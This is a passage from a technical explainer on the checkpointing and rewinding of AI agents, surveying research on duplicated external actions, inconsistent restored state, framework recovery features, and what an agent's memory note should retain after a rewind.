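Neither order works because the action and the record are in different systems, and no single operation changes both. A crash can always come after one has changed and before the other has. If the shop's agent sends the email and the harness crashes before saving a record, the checkpoint looks the same as if the agent had never sent the email, so the agent sends it again. If the harness saves the record first and crashes before the agent sends the email, the checkpoint looks the same as if the email had been sent, so the customer never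 gets one.

Developers can therefore only choose which error to risk. AWS's software for long-running programs has a setting for this. By default, an interrupted step runs again, which AWS recommends for operations that are safe to repeat. For charging a card or sending a one-off text message, it recommends running the step at most once. The customer then won't pay twice, but the shop may have to find out why a payment is missing.

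The agent could also ask the other system what happened. This often works, but Li proves that it can't always work for a request without a key. Suppose a payment request times out at time $t_0$. It may have been lost, or it may still be on its way and take effect at $t_0 + \delta$. Until the payment appears in the bank's records, every lookup gives the same answer in both cases, namely that there is no payment. An agent that always completes the task when the request was lost must send it again within some time $T$. Let $\lambda$ be the time the bank's records take to show a new payment. If

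$$\delta > T + \lambda$$

then the agent will also send the request again when the first one is still on its way, and the customer pays twice.

In Li's experiment, the delayed requests took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent them. The six leading models caused duplicates in 56% of these cases, although they usually checked first. If the longest possible delay is short and known, the agent can wait that long before checking, but few services publish such a limit.

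A search that returns out-of-date results has a similar effect. When the action had succeeded and the agent checked before trying again, the agent still caused a duplicate in 13.4% of cases if the service's records could lag behind, compared with 0.8% if they were always current. In Li's simulated mail service, new messages took two minutes to appear in a search of the sent folder. If an owner rewinds and immediately asks for the email again, even a careful agent could send a duplicate.

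For a deliberate rewind, it doesn't matter whether the action or its record came first. By the time the shop's owner rewinds, the agent has sent the email and the harness has recorded it, so going back to before step (b) removes the record. A record survives only if it is outside the recovery boundary, for example in a separate log of external effects.

### What frameworks tell developers

Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and coding assistants and found that none of them guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. They counted at least 45 reported issues, including eight or more for LangGraph. A LangGraph maintainer confirmed that the framework can rerun steps and said this would be difficult to fix. CrewAI users reported that emails went out twice.

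Many of the reports don't involve a rewind. For example, in LiveKit, a framework for voice agents, tools ran twice because the agent started preparing its reply early. So the survey shows that repeated actions are a common complaint, but not how many of those actions were caused by a rewind.

LangGraph leaves much of the protection against repeated actions to developers. LangChain's *Durable execution* recommends putting each action with an outside effect in its own task, because LangGraph saves the results of finished tasks. When a run resumes after an interruption, LangGraph uses those results instead of running the tasks again. It reruns any task that started but didn't finish, so LangChain also advises using idempotency keys or checking for an existing result.

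This advice is mainly about resuming an interrupted run. When a developer goes back to an earlier checkpoint on purpose, LangGraph repeats the later requests even if they succeeded the first time. An idempotency key can still help if the developer generates it in a separate node before the payment. The checkpoint after that node contains the key, so a run that restarts there sends the same key. If the developer goes back further, that node runs again and generates a new key.

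Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), another framework for building agents, has a rewind function that undoes a chosen user request and everything after it. It restores the session's own data and files, but not those shared across a user's sessions or the whole application. According to ADK's *Rewind sessions for agents*, developers are responsible for restoring any external systems their tools have changed. Google also advises against rewinding a session while it is active, because ADK doesn't update the data, the files and the log in a single step.

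After the rewind, ADK keeps the undone requests in its log but leaves them out of the context, so the model "effectively forgets" them. If the shop's owner had used an agent built with ADK, a developer could still look up in the log which customer got the email and what price it gave.

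## When is a restored state inconsistent, and how often does it happen?

A rewind can leave the conversation, the files and a customer's mailbox at different points in time, but this doesn't always mislead the agent. If a file hasn't changed for a week, every copy from that week is the same. Wu and colleagues define when a restored state is inconsistent, and they restored 1,735 agent runs to measure how often inconsistency occurs.

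### What the agent resumes with

Their model divides an agent system into $n$ components, of which a checkpoint covers a set $K$. After a rewind at time $t_r$, the agent resumes with

$$\hat{X} = (x_1, \dots, x_n,\; W^{t_r})$$

Here $x_i$ is the stored state of component $i$ if $i$ is in $K$, and the component's current state otherwise. $W^{t_r}$ is the outside world at the moment of the rewind.

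Suppose the shop's owner rewinds both the conversation and the files in Claude Code. $K$ then contains the conversation and `prices.py`. If the database is a file in the project folder, it is a component outside $K$, because the agent changed it with a shell command, and it keeps its present state, with the new column. The email is part of $W^{t_r}$.

### Effects without causes

Computer scientists had to decide what counts as a consistent state long before AI agents existed. In 1985, Chandy and Lamport's *Distributed Snapshots* compared the problem to photographing a sky full of migrating birds. The sky is too large for one picture, so several photographers capture parts of it at slightly different moments, and the combined picture should still be meaningful.

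In a worked example, two computers pass a single token back and forth. Suppose someone records the state of the first computer before it sends the token, and the state of the connection just after. The combined record shows two tokens, although the system never has more than one.

A rule in Elnozahy and colleagues' survey of crash recovery excludes such records. If one component's state shows that it has received a message, the sender's state must show that it sent the message. The sender's state may show a sent message that the receiver's state doesn't yet show as received, because the message may still be on its way.

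Wu and colleagues apply the rule to agents. Let $H(C_K)$ be all the events that the states in a checkpoint reflect, and let $e_a \prec e_b$ mean that event $e_a$ came before $e_b$ in a chain of cause and effect. The checkpoint is causally consistent if

$$e_b \in H(C_K) \;\text{ and }\; e_a \prec e_b \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; e_a \in H(C_K)$$

for every $e_a$ that belongs to a component in $K$. In other words, it contains no effect without its cause.

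In step (b) of the shop example, the agent calls the edit tool, the tool changes the line in `prices.py`, and a confirmation then enters the context. The table shows how the rule applies to the conversation and the file that the agent resumes with.

| What happened | Call in the context | Change in `prices.py` | Confirmation in the context | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files-only rewind | Yes | No | Yes | No: a confirmation without a change |
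| Conversation-only rewind | No | Yes | No | No: a change without a call |
| Joint rewind | No | No | No | Yes |
| Crash just after the harness saved the call | Yes | No | No | Yes: the edit hasn't happened yet |

Elnozahy and colleagues count a state as consistent, even if it never existed, as long as it could have occurred in a run without failures and fits what the system has already sent to the outside world. Suppose two subagents each rewrite one page of the shop's website without exchanging messages. The owner then restores one page, along with the records of the subagent that rewrote it, to a point before the rewrite. The restored page and the other subagent's new page may never have been online together, but they would have been if the first subagent had been slower.

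### When different dates do no harm

The rule compares histories rather than contents, so it can reject a state that wouldn't mislead anyone. Suppose the agent changed the rate to 25% on the abandoned branch and then changed it back to 20%. After a conversation-only rewind, the context is missing both edits, but the file contains the same line that the agent read in step (a), so the agent has no false belief about it.

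For the agent's work, then, a difference in dates matters only if the context asserts or relies on something that is now false. Wu and colleagues have a test of this kind for the outside world. They write $\Gamma(s, W) = 1$ if the judgments and assumptions in state $s$ that matter for security are valid in the world $W$, and $\Gamma(s, W) = 0$ if they aren't. When the harness makes the checkpoint, at time $t_c$, they are valid:

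$$\Gamma(s, W^{t_c}) = 1$$

There is a mismatch if, after the rewind,

$$\Gamma(s, W^{t_r}) = 0$$

After the joint rewind in the shop, the context contains one claim, that the rate is 20%, which is true of the restored file. The mailbox is at a later point than the conversation, but the context contains nothing about it, so there is no contradiction yet.

The result would be different if the agent had searched the sent mail before step (a) and noted that no customer had heard about a price change. The joint rewind would keep that note, but the email from step (e) would have made it false.

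An unstated assumption can also be false. If the owner repeats the request after the rewind, the agent will plan to email the customer, implicitly assuming that the customer hasn't already received the email.

Many steps leave nothing behind that could contradict the context. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a system for saving and restoring sandboxes, measured how often agents changed files or running programs in a step, meaning one exchange with the model. On terminal tasks, Claude Code changed neither in 87% of steps, and iFlow-cli changed neither in 70%. SWE-agent changed neither in 75% of steps while repairing code.

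A rewind usually covers more than one step, though. If a quarter of steps change something, scattered at random, a rewind across ten steps will cross at least one change about 94% of the time. In practice, changes probably come in bursts, which would lower that figure.

Whether a missing component matters also depends on the rest of the task. In the Crab paper's experiment, each sandbox crashed once, and recovery restored the conversation and the files but not the running programs. Every recovery was correct on the code repair tasks, which rarely needed a program to keep running. On the terminal tasks, only 28% of recoveries were correct with Claude Code and 42% with iFlow-cli.

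A state can pass every consistency test and still be a bad place to continue from. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, describe an agent that edits a document. Checkpoint A contains an approved version. Checkpoint B is newer and contains an experiment that failed a required check. Both are accurate copies of states that existed, but a harness that always restores the newest checkpoint will restore B. If the agent later repairs the document, the finished text won't show that it started from a rejected version.

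### Words that change their meaning

A joint rewind can contradict the world even if it restores every file, because the meaning of some words in the context depends on when or where they are read. Suppose the agent noted on Monday that the shop's sale "ends tomorrow". If the owner rewinds on Thursday to a checkpoint from Monday, the agent may read the restored note as meaning Friday instead of Tuesday.

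Wu and colleagues searched all 1,735 runs for expressions that make the saved state depend on external circumstances, and found 1,357. The eight most frequent account for just over half.

| Expression | Times found |
|---|---|
| "now" | 222 |
| "current state" | 178 |
| "this environment" | 87 |
| "currently" | 83 |
| "earlier" | 52 |
| "previous run" | 44 |
| "this task" | 41 |
| "here" | 39 |

A rewind in particular can make a phrase like "previous run" misleading. Suppose the agent plans to compare its next test results with those of the previous run, and the test program writes its log to a folder outside the checkpoint. After a joint rewind, the newest log in that folder comes from the abandoned branch. The agent would compare its new results with those from code that no longer exists.

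Most of these expressions are probably harmless. "This task" will usually mean the same task after a rewind, and "now" matters only if something relevant has changed. So the count measures how many sentences could change meaning, which is probably more than the number that did. Wu and colleagues recommend that agents instead save concrete values, such as a date, a version number or the name of an object. In the shop, "the sale ends on 9 June" would mean the same thing after the rewind.

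### Five kinds of failure

Wu and colleagues sort the ways in which a restored run can go wrong into five types.

- Missing internal state: the checkpoint leaves out a component of the agent system that the rest of the task needs. That component may keep a later state, as the shop's database does, or fall back to an earlier one. For example, an agent checks a configuration file and records that it is valid. After a crash, the system rebuilds the folder from a template but restores the record, and the agent deploys a file that nobody has checked.
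- Inconsistent internal state: the restored components contain an effect without its cause, such as a passed test for code that the rewind has removed.
- External mismatch: the world has changed so that $\Gamma = 0$. For example, an agent keeps a list of current employees who may receive confidential documents. One of them leaves the company, and a rewind brings back the list with that person's name on it.
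- Divergent replay: the agent runs the same steps again with a different result, and something from the original attempt no longer fits. An approval for one plan may then apply to another. Repeated rewinds can also turn a check into a lottery. If a release test tries only a random sample of cases, a second draw may miss the defect that the first one found.
- Unrecorded external effect: an action took effect in the outside world, and the rewind removed the record of it, as with the shop's email.

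They measured all five in LangGraph, CrewAI, Hermes, Cline and E2B, using tasks from two agent benchmarks. The 241 tasks from Terminal-Bench included configuring a system and training a model from a terminal, and the 106 from AgentBench included querying a database and doing errands in a simulated household. DeepSeek-V4 attempted all 347 tasks in each system, for a total of 1,735 runs.

The researchers' software recorded each run to its end, then restored a randomly chosen checkpoint with the system's own mechanism and, where necessary, ran the later steps again. It counted a failure only if it appeared after the restore. For divergent replay, the software repeated the later steps three times.

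The table shows the share of runs in which each type occurred at least once. A run can have several types, so the rates in a row don't add up to 100%.

| System | Missing internal state | Inconsistent internal state | External mismatch | Divergent replay | Unrecorded external effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
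| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |
| All runs | 67.2% | 28.2% | 11.4% | 67.7% | 2.3% |

Wu and colleagues warn against reading the rows as a ranking, because the systems make checkpoints at different moments. E2B has no automatic checkpoints, so the researchers took a snapshot after every tool call. A developer who takes snapshots only before risky steps would have fewer points to return to.

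### Why the rates differ so much

LangGraph and CrewAI have no inconsistent internal state in the table because their checkpoints contain only the framework's own records, which are saved together at a fixed point in the run. The files can still fail to match those records after a restore, but the researchers counted this as missing internal state, where both systems score very high, because the files are outside the checkpoint.

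E2B avoids both problems within the sandbox because it pauses the machine and copies files and memory together. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a faster system of this kind and how it keeps the two copies matched. The program that runs the agent's actions finishes its current action and then waits for the next command. The system copies the files and memory during this wait, so both copies show the state after the same action. When it restores them, it sends no new command until both are back.

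These zeros may not apply when the conversation is stored outside the sandbox. Wu and colleagues mention this possibility but don't say where the conversation was stored in their tests.

About 70% of runs became inconsistent when Hermes and Cline restored project files, which are separate from the conversation. In Hermes, this happens because `/rollback` removes at most one turn of the conversation, however old the checkpoint is. Nous Research intends this removal to make the agent's context match the restored files, but it does so only if the checkpoint comes from that last turn.

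Cline's rate of 72% is hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues attribute it to Cline letting users restore the files and the conversation separately, but they don't say which option their software used in the 347 runs. They name an option only for a separate demonstration, in which they restored the conversation alone. Restoring both should return them to the same point, so such a high rate suggests that the software used one of the partial options. If so, the rate applies to that option and not to Cline in general.

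Some other cells are puzzling too. Wu and colleagues say CrewAI had no external mismatches because it saves its checkpoint at the start of a task, before the agent has learned anything about the outside world. But they also write that CrewAI saved after each finished task in these tests. They give no reason for Cline's zero in the same column.

The study assumes that a framework acts correctly on what it has saved, but that isn't always true. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five frameworks with scripted sequences, without a language model. When Khan returned to a point where a LangGraph run had paused for a person's answer and gave a different answer, LangGraph saved the new answer but never used it. The record could then contain a "no" while the run continued as if the person had said yes. This happened in all five LangGraph versions he tried, and in all 40 attempts with each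 of the language models he later added.

Khan also found that, after restoring a checkpoint, CrewAI repeated finished steps that had outside effects, although its documentation says it doesn't rerun completed work. LangGraph repeated finished work after a sudden crash but not after a planned pause. He explicitly makes no claim about how common these faults are in practice.

### What the rates don't measure

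A rate of 67.2% doesn't mean that two thirds of rewinds cause trouble, partly because of the choice of restore points. A checkpoint picked at random from a finished run is, on average, near the middle, so rewinding to it discards about half of the work. A user is more likely to go back to just before a recent mistake, so the abandoned branch is shorter and less has changed.

The definition of a failure is also broad. Wu and colleagues call a piece of state "security-relevant" if changing it can make the task fail or alter its outcome, which covers nearly any file the task depends on. A changed file counts even if the agent would have opened it again anyway and noticed the change.

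Divergent replay is the clearest case. The researchers counted a replay as divergent when the repeated steps took a different path that could affect the outcome. Language models often behave differently on a second attempt, and users frequently rewind because they want a different attempt. In the shop, the agent diverges if it gives the new database column a different name the second time, but this does harm only if something else still uses the old name. Wu and colleagues found that replays diverged more easily if the restored state left the next step, the requirements or the environment unclear. That may be why E2B, which restores the most, has the lowest rate.

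Language models also did most of the labeling. They reconstructed each run, decided which pieces of state were relevant and proposed the failures, though the software then checked each one by restoring the checkpoint. Wu and colleagues then reviewed every case by hand and mostly agreed. About 40 of the 1,166 reports of missing internal state were false alarms, and the software had missed about one in ten of the unrecorded effects. This is reassuring about the labels, but the reviewers used the same broad definition.

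The 2.3% figure for unrecorded effects is probably too low for agents that handle email or payments. Most of the tasks involved local files, databases and simulated rooms, so they seldom had outside effects that could go unrecorded. When the same researchers tested 96 workflows that did send payments or messages, more than 90% of cases failed, but they interrupted every workflow at the worst moment.

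All these rates also apply only to runs that somebody has restored, and it is much less clear how often people do that. Nous Research writes that most Hermes users never use `/rollback`, but Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 survey, commissioned by the software company Kore.ai, in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action. Reversing an action can mean correcting it by hand, so both statements may be true.

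Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak (2026), in *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget*, examined 433 open-source LangGraph systems that run in containers. Of these, 265 had to keep conversations, paused runs or memories from one request to the next. A restart would lose this state in 37.4% of the 265, and replacing the container, as an ordinary update does, would lose it in 41.5%.

In such a case, the agent is in much the same position as if it had been rewound to the very beginning, because its records are gone but whatever it did in the outside world remains. Mastouri and colleagues got these percentages by reading code and configuration files. They also tested 12 of the systems, where 14 of the 16 failures they had predicted, including some of other kinds, occurred.

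### What users report

Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, looked for public reports of what happened when people used recovery features in real work. The search covered 50 systems: 26 coding harnesses, 12 other programs for running agents, and 12 research prototypes. It found 128 reports, none of them about a prototype.

Only 19 of the 128 describe a full recovery. In 54 the recovery was partial, in 45 it failed, and in 10 the outcome was unclear.

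| Feature | Reports | Full recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback or undo | 15 | 1 |
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| Logs of what the agent did | 25 | 7 |

One of the unsuccessful rollbacks is a mismatch like those Cursor users have encountered. A user of Kilo Code, a coding agent, reverted the main agent's edits, but its subagents' edits remained. In another case, a user of the coding agent Aider ran `/undo` on a bad edit and also lost their own changes that they hadn't yet committed to Git. Losing that work doesn't necessarily leave the agent with a false belief, so the count covers more than mismatches.

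Logs did comparatively well, and none of the 25 reports about them describes an outright failure. Logs don't restore anything themselves, but they let people find out what had happened and repair the damage.

Hapuarachchi points out that 1 in 15 does not mean rollback fails 14 times out of 15. For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users is GitHub issues, which people write mainly when something has broken. Suppose users of a harness try to undo 10,000 changes and 100 of the attempts fail. If users report ten of the failures and one of the 9,900 successes, ten of the eleven public reports will describe failures, even though only 1% of attempts failed.

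The counting method adds to the problem because Hapuarachchi recorded one outcome for each feature of each system, so the 15 rollback reports come from 15 different systems. A harness with millions of successful undos counts the same as one that hardly anyone uses. Language models classified the outcomes, and the two that worked independently gave the same grade in 298 of 400 cases. Hapuarachchi then checked every final label against the evidence, but no second person did.

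The makers of these harnesses could calculate a real failure rate, since their software can record every rewind, not just the ones users complain about. Hapuarachchi found that they rarely publish measurements of their own recovery features.

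## How much does a mismatch harm the agent's work, and what should the agent remember?

User reports show that rewinds go wrong, but not how much a mismatch harms the agent's work. Measuring that harm requires running the same tasks with and without a mismatch. Zhuang and colleagues did this with AgentRewind by switching off one part of the rewind at a time: the restored files, the restored context, or the note about what went wrong.

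### An agent that rewinds its own work

With AgentRewind, the model decides when to go back and how far. One extra tool lists up to 80 earlier checkpoints. A second takes the agent back to the checkpoint it picks and requires it to write a note "for the past agent". The harness then restores the files and the context, and adds the notes from all rewinds so far to the context as a single message. For commands run before the checkpoint, it uses the logged results instead of rerunning them.

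To test the system, Zhuang and colleagues built MettleBench, a set of 82 long engineering tasks. Each task has 5 to 12 requirements that depend on one another. In one task, the agent has to recover coworkers' work from deleted branches of a Git repository and remove leaked passwords from the repository's history. If it removes the passwords first, it permanently destroys that work.

The agent doesn't see the list of requirements. When it submits its work, a program checks them in order and describes the first one that the agent hasn't met. The run ends when the agent has met them all, or when five submissions in a row fail at the same requirement.

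The researchers compared four strategies, which gave these average success rates over three runs:

| Strategy | What happens after a rejected submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | The agent keeps working with the same files and context | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart | Files and context return to the start, and the agent gets a record of its past failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
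| Safety review | As in Continue, but throughout the run a small monitoring model blocks actions it considers unsafe | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | The agent can keep working or return to an earlier checkpoint with a note | 87.8% | 51.2% |

AgentRewind's lead was statistically significant in every comparison of success rates except the one with restarting under GPT-5.4 mini.

The earlier example of the six overwritten test files shows where the difference comes from. The agent that continued met nine of the ten requirements. The agent that restarted had to redo the library repair and the paperwork each time, and it didn't get everything right in any of its 26 restarts. Only the agent with AgentRewind met all ten, because the joint rewind saved both the original files and the finished repair.

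An agent that can't rewind has to repair the damage, and agents are poor at this. Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs that had ended in repeated failure and let the agent try again from that point. It completed 8% of the tasks when it could only continue, and 30% when it could also rewind.

Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested repair more directly in *SecondChance*. They collected 129 situations in which an agent had just made a mistake of its own and had twelve models continue from there. A typical mistake is switching on roaming for the wrong phone line, which produces an ordinary success message. The best model fully recovered in 16% of cases without help and in 27% when the researchers described the error and gave guidance on repairing it.

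This is a strict standard, because the agent had to undo the error, finish the task and, in some of the tests, tell the user what had happened. The researchers also knew of a working fix for only 57 of the 129 errors, and they proved that 15 had none. But a looser standard can hide damage. In one group of tasks, 84 attempts passed the usual test, but 40 of them left the original error in place, including cases with a duplicate payment.

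### What each half of the rewind contributes

Zhuang and colleagues then ran GPT-5.4 on the same 82 tasks with parts of AgentRewind switched off. For comparison, the table includes the agent without any rewind.

| Version | Context | Files | Note | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint rewind with a note (full AgentRewind) | Goes back | Go back | Yes | 87.8% |
| Files-only rewind with a note | Stays | Go back | Yes | 65.9% |
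| No rewind | Stays | Stay | No | 62.2% |
| Joint rewind without a note | Goes back | Go back | No | 51.2% |
| Conversation-only rewind with a note | Goes back | Stay | Yes | 43.9% |

With conversation-only rewinds, the agent completed 36 of the 82 tasks, compared with 51 when it couldn't rewind at all. An agent that keeps working after a mistake has a record of what it did. A conversation-only rewind removes that record but leaves the damage on disk. In the Git task, an agent that had already destroyed its colleagues' work would return to a point in the conversation when that work was still recoverable.

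The agent carried a note in this version too, which may have made matters worse instead of helping. Zhuang and colleagues write that they changed only one setting in each version, and they describe no message telling the restored agent that its files had stayed as they were. When the agent wrote the note, it probably expected the files to be rewound too. In the task with the broken test files, it might have warned its past self that the wrong setting would overwrite them, when it already had. A more accurate note could have prevented some of the confusion, but it couldn't have restored the files.

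With files-only rewinds, the agent succeeded on only three more tasks than it did without a rewind. The success rate without a rewind varied by about two percentage points between runs (one standard deviation), and the researchers don't report the variation for partial rewinds. So the difference isn't good evidence that restoring the files alone helps. The gap between files-only and joint rewinds is 18 tasks, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

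Users who restore only the files may lose more than this experiment suggests, because the agent in the experiment had requested the rewind itself and had written a note about it. An agent has neither advantage when its user restores the files without telling it.

The result for the version without a note is the most surprising, because the agent did worse than with no rewind even though its context and files agreed perfectly. This is probably because it repeated its mistakes. After a rewind, the harness sends the model the same messages as the first time, and the researchers had set the model to choose its most likely output, so it will usually make the same decision again.

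A person who rewinds normally types something different afterwards, which breaks the repetition. The 51.2% figure therefore applies to agents that rewind on their own, and is weak evidence about users who go back and rephrase a request.

The other figures may not fully apply to everyday work either. The researchers designed MettleBench around tasks in which the order of steps matters and many operations can't be undone with ordinary tools. AgentRewind's advantage over continuing was much smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 tasks, where it scored 83.1% against 78.7%. On MettleBench, the advantage was modest for short tasks and grew with their length. The researchers tested partial rewinds only on MettleBench, so a mismatch may well do less harm on ordinary tasks.

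The number of mismatches also varied, because the agent could rewind any number of times. An agent confused by one partial rewind could make another and become more confused. The figures measure the effect on a task when every rewind is partial, so we can't tell from them how much harm a single mismatch does.

### Is forgetting the problem?

A conversation-only rewind makes the agent forget its recent work and return to outdated beliefs. An experiment on shortened histories helps separate the two effects.

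*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested how well models summarize a long run so that an agent can continue from the summary. In part of the study, the researchers stopped successful coding runs after a quarter, half or three quarters of the steps. Claude Opus 4.8 then continued from the partly finished files with the original instructions but no history, and with only as many steps as the successful run had still needed. For comparison, the model also started again from the original files with the same step limit, or continued from the partly finished files with a summary.

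| Point at which the run stopped | Original files, no history | Half-finished files, no history | Half-finished files and a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 35.5% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| 75% | 15.6% | 71.9% | 86.1% |

An agent that had forgotten everything could still use the work it found on disk. It did better than an agent that started again, partly because the step limit left little time to redo the work at the later points.

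Forgetting did harm the agent's work, since the researchers had chosen only tasks that the model had solved in all three attempts. A summary recovered about 14 points of the loss at the two later stages and none at the first, when there was little history to lose.

The agent here was in much the same position as one whose conversation alone had been rewound to the start of a session, yet it did far better than AgentRewind's agent did when only its context went back. Two differences could explain this. The files contained good work from a run that went on to succeed, whereas an agent usually rewinds because something has gone wrong. The context also contained no old readings of the files, so nothing in it could be out of date. The models and tasks differ too, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters more, but it suggests that forgetting alone doesn't explain why a conversation-only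 rewind does so much harm.

It also supports a user who keeps a working fix but drops the hour of conversation that led to it, because the agent can find the fix on disk.

When the files contain failed work, even an accurate history may not help. Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a test in which five models took over terminal tasks that a weaker model had failed. Their average success rate was 11.2%, versus 26.3% when they started from clean files. The leftover files alone lowered performance, adding a summary of the failed actions lowered it further, and adding the complete list of actions instead lowered it most. Letta sells software for managing what agents remember. The models are more than a year old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

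Zhuang and colleagues' agent did much better with a note about its failures, but it read the note after the failed work had gone. Letta's models could see both the record of the failure and its results, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. A record of a failed attempt may be most useful once the rewind has removed the attempt.

### What belongs in the note

Some products already have an equivalent of rewind memory. In Kimi CLI, a terminal agent, the model can send its context back to an earlier checkpoint and insert a message there, according to *kimi cli*. Deciding what to put in the message is difficult because too little detail lets the agent repeat its mistake, and copying too much from the abandoned branch brings back stale beliefs.

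Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, propose rules for this. In their system, Rollback-Induced Reflection, the agent can ask to rewind, but a reviewer has to agree. The reviewer is the same model with different instructions, and it also checks the run every four to eight steps, even when the agent hasn't asked to rewind. If the reviewer decides on a rewind, the system looks for the latest checkpoint without the obstacle, to keep as much good work as possible.

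The system stores its memory $M$ outside the checkpoints. It has four parts:

- $G$, the goal of the task, which never changes;
- $E$, knowledge about the environment, such as what the agent has found, which possibilities it has ruled out, and what an action requires;
- $H$, a history of what earlier attempts achieved and how;
- $F$, an analysis of why the latest attempt failed and under what conditions.

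In a rewind from step $t$ to step $k$, the context and the workspace return to their earlier states while the memory moves forward:

$$(c_t, s_t, M) \;\rightarrow\; (c_k, s_k, M^{+})$$

$$M^{+} = (G,\; E \cup \Delta E,\; H \cup \Delta H,\; F_{\text{new}})$$

New knowledge $\Delta E$ and new history $\Delta H$ join the old entries, while the new failure analysis replaces the old one.

The memory deliberately leaves out the agent's current state, such as where it is or what a file contains. The restored context and workspace already provide that, and a description from the abandoned branch would probably be wrong.

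In a simulated household, for example, an agent had to put a soap bottle on the toilet. It searched three cabinets, took a spray bottle from the third by mistake, and put that on the toilet. The rewind returned the spray bottle to its cabinet, but the agent's memory still held the list of what each cabinet contained. The agent searched the countertop next and found the soap bottle.

Even an observation about what a cabinet contains can become false. If the agent had looked into the third cabinet again after taking the spray bottle, it would have found the cabinet empty. The rewind would then have put the bottle back, making that observation wrong. Yu and colleagues therefore say that the agent should recheck any observation that depends on an action the rewind has undone.

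Their instructions for writing the memory include other useful rules. The memory must record the conditions under which something failed, because a bare statement that it doesn't work will stop the agent from ever trying it again. A failed search shows only that the agent didn't find the object in the places it examined, so the memory mustn't claim that the object doesn't exist. It also mustn't record plans or guesses as events. The failure analysis and the history mustn't contain instructions for the next attempt, since the agent should decide its next move from the restored state.

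### Sorting the shop's notes

Suppose the agent in the shop has reached step (e), and the owner rewinds both the conversation and the files to just before step (b). The table sorts five notes the agent could have written at the end of the abandoned branch.

| Note | What to do with it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The tests run only from the project's main folder | Keep | It describes how the project works, which the rewind doesn't change |
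| A customer received an email with a price based on 25% | Keep | The rewind can't recall the email |
| The database has the new column | Re-check | It depends on whether the checkpoint covered the database |
| The rate in `prices.py` is 25% | Drop | The file contains 0.20 again |
| The tests pass | Drop | They ran on a version that the rewind has removed |

The last note is the easiest to keep by mistake, because it sounds like a lasting achievement. The agent could safely reword it as something like "the tests passed with the rate at 25%", which remains true because it describes the past.

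If only the conversation were rewound, `prices.py` would still contain 0.25, so the same notes about the rate and the tests would be true. The agent would need them because its restored context contains the old rate. The agent therefore can't write a good note without knowing which parts the rewind will restore. This may be why the notes went wrong when Zhuang and colleagues left the files unrestored.

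The email doesn't fit well into Yu and colleagues' scheme. It belongs in the history, but they tell the agent that nothing in the history still holds, because the rewind has undone it. The agent could therefore conclude that the email was undone and send it again. This problem can't arise in the household and science tasks, where a rewind restores everything the agent can change. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that restoring a checkpoint can't retract a sent email. An agent that deals with customers would need a separate list of actions that remain in effect.

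### How much the memory helps

Yu and colleagues tested the two halves of their method on 271 tasks in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. They counted a task as complete only if the agent got the full score. The "notes only" version gave the agent notes without rewinding anything. The "rewind only" version rewound both the context and the simulated world but gave the agent no notes.

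| Model | Plain agent | Notes only | Rewind only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 31.37% | 33.95% | 35.42% | 36.67% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.89% | 70.48% | 69.37% | 76.75% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.11% | 75.64% | 74.17% | 79.70% |

Notes and rewinds together did best with all three models. With DeepSeek-V3, they added almost 9 points to the plain agent's success rate, while notes alone added 2.6 and rewinds alone 1.5. This suggests that each makes the other more useful, but results from the other two models don't confirm it. The combined gain was exactly the sum of the separate gains with Qwen3.8-27B and smaller than the sum with Qwen3-14B.

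Rewinding without notes did slightly better than the plain agent here, whereas in AgentRewind its success rate was well below that of an agent that couldn't rewind. But Yu and colleagues withheld the notes only from the agent that did the task. The system that decided when and where to rewind still had them, so it could avoid going back to a checkpoint that had already failed to help. AgentRewind's agent had to make that decision itself, without any record of its earlier rewinds.

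The choice of checkpoint mattered too. With Qwen3.8-27B, an agent that had notes but always went back to the beginning completed 71.59% of the tasks, fewer than one that had notes and never went back. Rewinding too far discards good work, and the agent uses up steps repeating it.

The full method needed few rewinds, averaging 0.92 per task with DeepSeek-V3. Most of the overhead came from the reviewer and the other supporting steps, which needed about ten additional model calls per task.

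Yu and colleagues also ran two other sets of tasks with the same three models, and their method had the highest success rate in eight of the nine combinations of model and task set. The exception was Qwen3.8-27B on GAIA, a set of questions that an agent answers by searching the web, reading files and running code. The model answered 50.66% of the questions correctly with their method and 52.63% with an older method called Reflexion. After an agent fails, Reflexion resets everything to the start and gives the next attempt a written reflection on what went wrong.

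Yu and colleagues blame the limit of 24 steps, which left the agent little time to benefit from a rewind. They also write in one place that the limit applied separately to each of Reflexion's two attempts, so Reflexion may have had more steps. Another possible reason is that an agent searching the web for an answer changes very little, so there is less for a rewind to restore, and a good note may be nearly all the agent needs. In any case, the difference is only two percentage points.

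### When the note is wrong

A false belief in the memory can do more harm than one in the context, because the next rewind won't remove it. Yu and colleagues describe an agent in the simulated household that had to clean a cloth and put it on the countertop. The agent could hold only one object at a time, and it first picked up a hand towel. When it then tried to take the cloth, the simulation returned only "Nothing happens."

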